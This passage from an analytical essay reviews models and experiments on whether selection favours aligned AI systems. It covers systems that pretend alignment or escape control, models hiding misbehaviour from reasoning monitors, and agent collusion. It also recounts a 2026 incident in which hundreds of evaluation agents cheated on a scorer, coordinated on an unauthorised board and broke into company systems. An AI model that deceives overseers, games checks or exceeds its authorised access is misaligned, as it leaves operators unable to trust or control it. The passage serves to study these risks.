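People can also favour aligned systems by helping them after something goes wrong. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies competition between *lineages*, groups of AI instances that share weights and an inherited policy. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

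In a normal generation, a self-directed instance spends all its earnings on new instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, so it leaves fewer successors. With probability p, a generation instead has a *shock* that hits every instance at once, such as a failure of shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance leaves successors only if people restore it or it can restore itself.

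People try to restore the instances that have helped them, but they make mistakes. They restore an aligned instance with probability s, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. They may also use the same judgement to give out rewards in normal generations, and each reward is worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns.

A lineage's *aligned share* is the fraction of its instances that help people. As with good and bad years, selection favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal generations, but if people target perfectly and systems can't restore themselves, the first shock wipes it out. A lineage whose instances all help survives shocks well but grows more slowly in normal generations. A lineage in which only some instances help can have a higher long-run growth rate than either.

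### How much alignment selection favours

Write r = 2s − 1 for the difference between the chances that people restore an aligned and a self-directed instance, and h for the capacity of systems to restore themselves, as a fraction of the human capacity. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 has three parts:

- If s = 1/2, people can't tell aligned instances from the others, and selection favours no alignment.
- If s is above 1/2 and r × B ≥ c, targeted rewards cover the cost of alignment, and selection favours full alignment.
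- If s is above 1/2 and r × B < c, the favoured aligned share is

p × (1 + (1 − s) × B)/(c − r × B) − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/r − (1 − p) × h/r

with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

The condition r × B ≥ c resembles Hamilton's rule, with relatedness replaced by r, which measures how reliably help goes to helpers.

The third part describes alignment as insurance. The first term is the value of protection against shocks. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get for free through people's mistakes, and the third subtracts what systems can provide for themselves. Without rewards, the first term is just p/c. Suppose a shock comes once in 50 generations (p = 0.02) and helping people costs 5 percent of an instance's earnings (c = 0.05):

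| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, relative to human capacity | Reward | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | None | 28% |
| 75% | None | None | 0 |
| 90% | One-fifth | None | 3% |
| 90% | One-fifth | 3% | 40% |
| 90% | One-fifth | 6.25% | 100% |

Without rewards or self-restoration, accuracy must exceed about 78 percent for selection to favour any alignment. If systems can restore themselves at 20 percent of human capacity, the threshold rises to 89 percent. At 41 percent of human capacity or more, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

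Rewards work better than rescue in this model because instances receive rewards in 49 of every 50 generations, while help after a shock matters in only one. Once r × B reaches c, alignment is favored in normal generations too, and self-restoration no longer weakens it.

The insurance requires a lineage to contain both kinds of instance. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose instances all take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the same figures and no rewards or self-restoration, it favours full alignment only if accuracy is above about 92 percent. Copies of one model given the same instructions often behave alike, so this case may be closer to present systems.

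### Benefits that every lineage shares

An aligned lineage could also increase its own growth indirectly if its services make people richer, because they can then afford to restore and run more AI systems. But if people spend the money on all lineages alike, every lineage's growth rate rises by the same amount, so this doesn't change the odds between them.

Suppose 40 percent of one lineage's instances help people and none of its rival's do, but people restore both lineages without distinction. The helpful lineage shrinks by 2 percent relative to its rival in every normal generation. After 100 such generations, the ratio of its instances to its rival's has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value, however much it has enriched the people who keep both lineages running. Dependence on people therefore favours alignment only if people treat helpful systems better than unhelpful ones.

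### When systems need less help

Selection can also weaken the dependence itself. Lo and Zhao let lineages spend part of their earnings on restoring themselves. At 90 percent accuracy, a lineage that spends a unit of earnings on helping people gains 16 times the help that one restored instance receives. If spending that unit on its own recovery would protect the lineage more, selection favours self-reliance and no alignment at all. The change is abrupt because a lineage gains nothing by spending on the less effective form of protection.

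Dependence can also fall without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, the help available per instance shrinks as the AI population grows. Suppose self-restoration starts at 5 percent of the help people can offer each instance. At 90 percent accuracy, the favoured aligned share is then about 22 percent. Once the AI population is four and a half times as large, self-restoration is about 23 percent of that help, and the favoured share is zero. The share stays at zero if the systems can keep growing without people.

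Even if some AI activity stays aligned, its share may be too small to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equal and opposite and grow without limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be aligned in the long run, but perfect targeting sustains only 40 percent in the example. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines to zero.

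AI systems that can't restore themselves are less dangerous because, as the human population declines, people can restore fewer of them, and shocks then shrink the AI population. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, such systems can't drive the human population to zero.

They also drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for the model's parameters. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough alignment for people in 2.4 percent of the combinations, compared with 36.4 percent with rewards of 20 percent. They caution that these aren't probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain, since there is no record of failures that eliminate every instance except those that someone restores. Developers normally bring a failed service back from stored weights because they want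 the revenue, whether or not it helped anyone else. A real outage therefore puts much less pressure on a lineage than a shock in the model.

### When people stop checking

Telling aligned systems from others takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao model two kinds of people, those who check whether a system is aligned before they help it and those who help at random. If the benefits of aligned AI reach both kinds equally, the checkers' share of the population falls to zero, because only they spend effort on checking. As their share falls, help is targeted less at aligned systems, and alignment declines too.

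Checkers can last if they keep part of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people check, as in a stag hunt. Suppose checkers are 90 percent accurate. Random helpers are right half the time, so average accuracy exceeds the 78 percent threshold only if at least 69 percent of people check. Below that share, systems gain nothing by helping, and checking has no benefit. Above it, more checking leads to more alignment, which makes checking more worthwhile.

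In the model, checking disappears because checkers have fewer descendants, which would take many human generations. Real users could stop checking within months if it seemed a waste of time, so the free-riding problem may develop much faster than the model implies. Users can also avoid the problem more easily, since a government or an insurer could pay inspectors on everyone's behalf. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model, which has only two inherited types, leaves out institutions.

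### Control that is later lifted

People currently have a stronger tool than rewards, because they can refuse to run a system at all. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that removes a fraction of a system's successors if inspectors judge it to be self-directed. Systems can respond by complying, by paying to look aligned, or by paying to replicate where people have no control. In one example without shocks, compliance costs 10 percent of a system's successors, looking aligned costs 15 percent, escape costs 20 percent, and inspectors are wrong one time in ten. The table gives each type's growth factor, relative to a self-directed system without a penalty:

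| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Heavier penalties favour systems that only look aligned, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake and never catch the pretenders. Lo and Zhao compare this to a real experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

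The results depend on inspectors making mistakes. If inspection were perfect and there were no way to pretend or escape, any penalty larger than the payoff lost by being aligned would be enough, and a heavier one would do no harm.

Even if control produces genuinely aligned systems, selection starts to undo this once people lift the control. The population then moves towards the share of aligned systems favoured by the help and rewards that remain, whatever its mix at the time. If helping people reduces a system's copies by 5 percent each generation, and people no longer distinguish between systems, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in 50 AI generations. If no self-directed systems are present when people lift the control, the least aligned type present takes over, and alignment falls further only if a mutation produces a less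 aligned type.

The decline can be hard to notice at first. In simulations where people still favored aligned systems when restoring AIs after lifting control, the average aligned share stayed at 87 percent or more over the first 50 AI generations. The long-run averages in the three cases were 48, 38 and 20 percent, and getting close to them typically took 600 to 2,200 generations. That is at least 150 years at Lo and Zhao's fastest rate of one generation every three months. Over such a period, developers' decisions to retrain or replace systems would probably matter more than this selection.

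### Why the two models disagree about accuracy

In Ely and Szentes's model, no accuracy below 100 percent protects people, while in Lo and Zhao's, 78 percent accuracy can be enough to favour some alignment. The models differ in what people have to detect. Ely and Szentes allow mutants that are misaligned by any amount, and the least misaligned are the hardest to detect. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance provides either the full service or none, and people judge both cases with the same accuracy.

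Each result weakens under the other model's assumption. If software could make either exactly one copy of itself or at least 1.2, every mutant would be detectable from the noisy readings in the example, and the market could keep the efficient outcome stable. In the other model, if instances could give people 4.9 percent of their earnings and still pass for ones that give 5 percent, they would save a little in every normal generation and lose almost nothing after a shock. Selection would then favour giving slightly less, and this could repeat until people noticed the difference.

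Real misalignment probably includes both outright violations and differences of degree. When an agent copies itself to a server without permission, its operators can clearly classify that as forbidden, so imperfect checks may be enough to keep such agents rare. An assistant that recommends slightly more AI services than its users need differs from an honest one only in degree. Users would have to compare many recommendations to notice, and meanwhile the assistant would be creating demand for more systems like itself.

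## How strategies spread among language-model agents

Unlike the machines and lineages in the economists' models, which follow fixed rules, language-model agents can act differently from one situation to the next and can persuade each other, so a modeller can't simply assign them a growth rate. Several researchers have instead made them play repeated games and used the scores to decide which agents to copy. Others have studied agents that adopt strategies from one another without being copied themselves.

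### Tournaments between language models and fixed programs

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them began with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and two were language models from Google and OpenAI. The models received the rules, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round, and were prompted to maximise their score. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, making 276 matches per phase. Each strategy's average score per move then determined how many copies of it entered the next phase.

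The chance that a match ended after each round mattered most. When it was 75 percent, most matches lasted a single round. Google's model cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 4, 8 and 17 before falling to 16. The other eight places in the final population went to a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and was gone by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 10 percent, Google's model cooperated in 85 percent of its moves and stayed at two copies, while OpenAI's rose from two to three. A program that guesses its opponent's strategy rose to seven.

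The result of the invasion test is the same when defectors are much rarer. If matches last 1.33 rounds on average, a lone defector among reciprocators earns about 5.3 points a match while they earn 4 from each other, so defection spreads from any starting share. In ten-round matches, defection disappears. A developer who had watched Google's model only in long matches would have seen it mostly cooperate and would not have learned how it plays short ones.

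Over the whole 75 percent tournament, the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 2.21 points a move for Google's and 2.17 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's average came only from the first two phases, when many opponents still cooperated. Google's probably fell later, when it mostly met its own copies and both sides earned 1. Google's model made conditions worse for all types, including itself, as the efficient microbe did in the chemostat.

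The copying rule makes these tournaments a poor test of whether rare strategies can spread. Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of agents by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to whole agents. A strategy with ten copies gains another if it scores 2.5 percent above average. One with two copies needs about 12 percent, and one with a single copy about 22 percent, unless it benefits from a final adjustment that keeps the total at 24. The rounding may also explain why all twelve strategies stayed at two copies throughout one tournament with a 25 percent chance of ending, since any strategy scoring within about 12 percent of the average would have kept its two copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpreted this result as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. They ran each condition only once.

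The rarest entrant in any of the tournaments was a player that moves at random. The researchers put it back into one population at every phase, where it made up about 4 percent of the agents and never gained a second copy. A random player does badly against almost any opponent, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a capable newcomer could spread.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies from four newer models

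Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write strategies for the same game. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs. The study used three prompt styles, giving twelve combinations of model and prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated a Moran process with twelve agents, each drawing strategies at random from one of the three sets, until one attitude had replaced the others. Each condition had 500 runs.

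Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share. The table compares this with how often the aggressive agents won, from the lowest of the twelve combinations to the highest:

| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start | Moves that flip by mistake | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | None | 33% | 2–27% |
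| 4, 4 and 4 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2 and 2 | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2 and 2 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

When agents made no mistakes, selection worked against the aggressive agents in every combination. Mistakes helped them, presumably because cooperators who retaliate against a mistake lose points to each other. With mistakes, aggressive agents beat the neutral expectation in three combinations, all with Google models.

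These simulations included small minorities of cooperative agents, but the aggressive agents never started below a third. The payoffs that Zúñiga Bolívar reports are still enough to work out whether rare aggressive agents could invade. In all twelve combinations, a lone aggressive agent among cooperators earned less per round than the cooperators earned from each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plainest prompt, it earned 1.89 and they earned 2.98. In nine of the twelve, a lone cooperator among aggressive agents earned more than they did, for example 1.89 against 1.00. So without mistakes, none of these aggressive types could invade cooperators, and the cooperators could usually invade them. Matches of 1,000 rounds favour this result because they leave plenty of time to retaliate.

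Prompting the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative ones. With this prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 91 percent as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61 percent. Exploitation may therefore put better strategists at less of a disadvantage, though in these matches the aggressive strategies still earned less.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that results varied more with the developer than with the model's generation, but cautions against treating the developer as the cause, because each developer's own model also wrote the code and Google's two models differed considerably. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an unresolved conflict with Willis and colleagues, who found that newer models produced worse outcomes for the group in populations of hundreds of agents that imitated one another.

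### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read its opponent's code before it acts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had one model, Kimi-K2, write such programs under three sets of instructions. Plain maximisers sought the highest score, cooperative maximisers sought it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive maximisers used deception wherever it helped. Each pair played ten times and could rewrite its programs between games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs over ten runs and put them into the replicator equation, starting with equal shares of the three types.

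In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. The plain maximisers took over from every starting mix, so the equation predicts that they could invade either of the other types when rare. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative maximisers and of deceptive maximisers were both stable, which is a priority effect.

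The agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents in either game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did well in the prisoner's dilemma because programs like tit-for-tat are easy to write, while a program that protects itself on a grid is harder. If they are right, cooperation between agents depends partly on how easily the agents can write programs that retaliate.

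The three studies compare as follows:

| Study and condition | Exploitative type | Starting share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 75% chance of ending | Google's model | 8% | Two-thirds of the agents after four rounds of copying |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending, newer models | Google's model | 8% | No change |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, no mistakes | Aggressive strategies | 33% | Took over in 2–27% of runs |
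| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Coin Game | Plain maximisers | 33% | Took over |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, prisoner's dilemma | Deceptive maximisers | 33% | Stable once established, as were cooperators |

In these studies, no experimenter put a single capable exploiter into a large population of cooperators. The exploiters also followed their prompts, so they were aligned in the narrow sense. The studies test whether agents gain by exploiting others. An agent that disobeys the people responsible for it could do well or badly in the same games, depending on whether its disobedience harms other agents.

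### Contagion and critical mass

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that cooperative agents occasionally built the core of an opponent's program into their own, which is conversion on a small scale. Whether a rare strategy can spread this way depends on what it takes to convert an agent.

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to convert an agent. A strategy can then grow from a single agent only if each converted agent converts more than one other, on average, before operators reset it. This number corresponds to lifetime offspring number in biology. Suppose a converted agent exchanges messages with five others a day and 4 percent of those contacts take up its strategy, so that it makes 0.2 converts a day. If operators reset it after ten days on average, it makes two converts and the strategy can spread. If they reset it after four days, it makes 0.8 and the strategy dies out.

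A strategy that starts with one agent, and that each agent passes to two others on average, still dies out half the time if contacts and resets happen at random. If six in ten agents would never adopt the strategy, the average falls from two to 0.8.

In threshold adoption, an agent changes only after it has seen enough others do so. Suppose each agent looks at the last choices of ten others, picked at random, and adopts the strategy for the next round if at least three of them used it:

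| Share using the strategy at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 99.7% |

The tipping point is about 13 percent, similar to the minimum share that reciprocators need to spread among defectors. A lone user in a population of thousands never converts anyone, because no agent sees the three users it needs to see before adopting. Under threshold adoption, a rare strategy can spread only if many agents take it up at once or if its users form a cluster of agents that mostly see one another. Under simple contagion, it only has to persist and be removed slowly.

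### Collusion among eight agents

*Alignment Tipping Process* uses a game with an explicit threshold. In each of three rounds, eight agents running on the model Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and if too few did, every colluder lost 20 percent. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, all eight saw everyone's choices and the results. Because the possible gain equals the possible loss, an agent can expect to profit from colluding only if it thinks the group will more likely than not reach the threshold.

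The researchers compared the original model with two versions that they had trained not to collude. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. The other learned by reinforcement, earning a reward for good choices. With a threshold of four colluders, the first round went as shown below. The last column is a calculation that assumes each agent chose independently:

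| Model | Agents that colluded in the first round | Chance that at least four of eight collude |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 77% | 98% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 57% | 78% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 36% | 31% |

Reinforcement cut the collusion rate by about half and the chance of reaching the threshold by about two-thirds. When adoption has a threshold, training can prevent a cascade without making every agent refuse.

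Collusion spread in later rounds when the threshold was two or four colluders, even among the trained agents, but declined when it was six or eight, often almost to zero by the third round. In one group of reinforcement-trained agents with a threshold of four, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some that had hesitated at first later reasoned that the others would probably collude again.

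In the *Alignment Tipping Process* experiment, collusion spread when a large minority or a majority of agents had first chosen it on their own, and died out when fewer had. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that "even rare or localized alignment violations can propagate socially." No run began with one colluder among seven agents that would otherwise have refused. The samples also seem small, since the three first-round percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, or one decision by each of eight agents in each of seven scenarios.

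A second experiment, more informative about rarity, had eight agents bargain over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. The researchers varied the split from one against seven to seven against one, and counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its assigned direction. Violations were most common in the lopsided groups, where agents on the smaller side tended to give in to the majority. Such conformity protects an established strategy against a rare one, whichever of the two is aligned. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely gave in, so the training that makes aligned residents steadfast could also make a misaligned newcomer hard to change.

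### How many committed agents can change a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how newcomers that never adopt a group's convention affect a group that has settled on one. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter without consulting each other, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few games, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group. Groups of 24 still agreed on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

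The agents learned by a simple rule. In one model's early games, agents repeated their letter more than 99 percent of the time after matching their partner and switched 97 percent of the time after failing to match. Some letters won more often than others, even when agents with no memory had chosen them equally often. This bias arose from the agents' interactions, so tests of single agents would have missed it.

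Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The smallest share that could overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B, which was one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama-2-70b. The Llama-3-70B experiment is the only one described here in which one newcomer changed a whole group.

That agent succeeded because the group's convention was weak. Each model had a strong letter and a weak one, and a group that had settled on the weak letter was much easier to move. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned their weak letter even without committed agents. The newcomer also had an advantage over ordinary invaders because it never switched back, however many points it lost. Below the critical share, the committed agents didn't disappear, and the group stayed mixed. A misaligned agent with a fixed goal could persist in the same way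 if nobody removed it for performing badly.

The thresholds may be too high for most of the models. The researchers counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might succeed given more time. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and neither letter conflicted with anything the models had learned in training. Agents should be harder to move toward a convention that their training discourages. In human experiments with games of this kind, the critical share was about 25 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the critical share depends on how groups meet, and cautions that simulating societies with language-model agents is still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently.

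### Who joined the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these experiments. It happened while OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main participant was a highly capable research model that the company uses only internally and was running under reduced safeguards. The agents communicated without authorisation and broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

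OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, had shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to a short summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it.

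Chassang collects passages from the published reports that show how individual agents came to take part. The agent that started the board posted its research on cheating, along with a mistaken belief about how the task was scored. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task found the board and accepted the belief. It decided to delegate work and began organising hundreds of other agents. A third agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because it reasoned that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were "doing it". Another saw what was happening on the board, judged it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

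These accounts are good evidence that conversion happens among capable agents, because the agents that took up the plan already existed and neither the organiser nor the founder of the board had created them. Chassang points out that the official reports don't suggest that agents made full copies of themselves, as farms do in his model. He compares the spread of ideas on the board to plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, sometimes across species.

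The board also kept the strategy available to agents that started later. If a strategy survives in shared text, new agents can still read it after the converted agent that wrote it is reset. In the contagion example, the average number of converts would depend on how long the messages last, and deleting them could matter more than resetting agents.

### What the incident leaves open

It's unclear from the accounts whether the plan spread by simple contagion or by threshold adoption. One agent adopted a belief from a single predecessor, which looks like simple contagion. Another continued partly because its peers were taking part, which could mean a threshold, but its quoted reasoning doesn't include how many there were. Very different processes could produce the final count of 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 percent. If each convert at first won over 1.5 others, and agents converted only once,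 the spread would stop at about that share. The share would also be about the same if every agent decided independently, with a 58 percent chance of joining.

Telling these apart requires knowing how many participants each agent had seen when it decided, and how many agents saw the same messages but didn't join. The roughly 500 that didn't join can't all count as refusals, because some may have been busy with other work or never read the plan.

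Most of the activity came from one model, and the agents faced similar tasks and a common incentive to cheat, so this was not a case of a few misaligned agents invading an aligned population. Agents with the same disposition may act alike even if they never communicate, and the first to cheat may have differed from the rest mainly in timing. Running the same evaluation with and without a message board would show how much of the cheating came from agents converting one another.

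Reduced safeguards and slow removal also helped the strategy spread. The agents coordinated for days, which gave each one time to recruit others. OpenAI (2026) claims that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, converted agents in ordinary use would have much less time to recruit others, but this is the company's own assessment of its defences.

The investigators' evidence also covers only one week, because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That is long enough to see agents joining but too short to show how long they would have kept to the strategy, which the contagion condition also requires.
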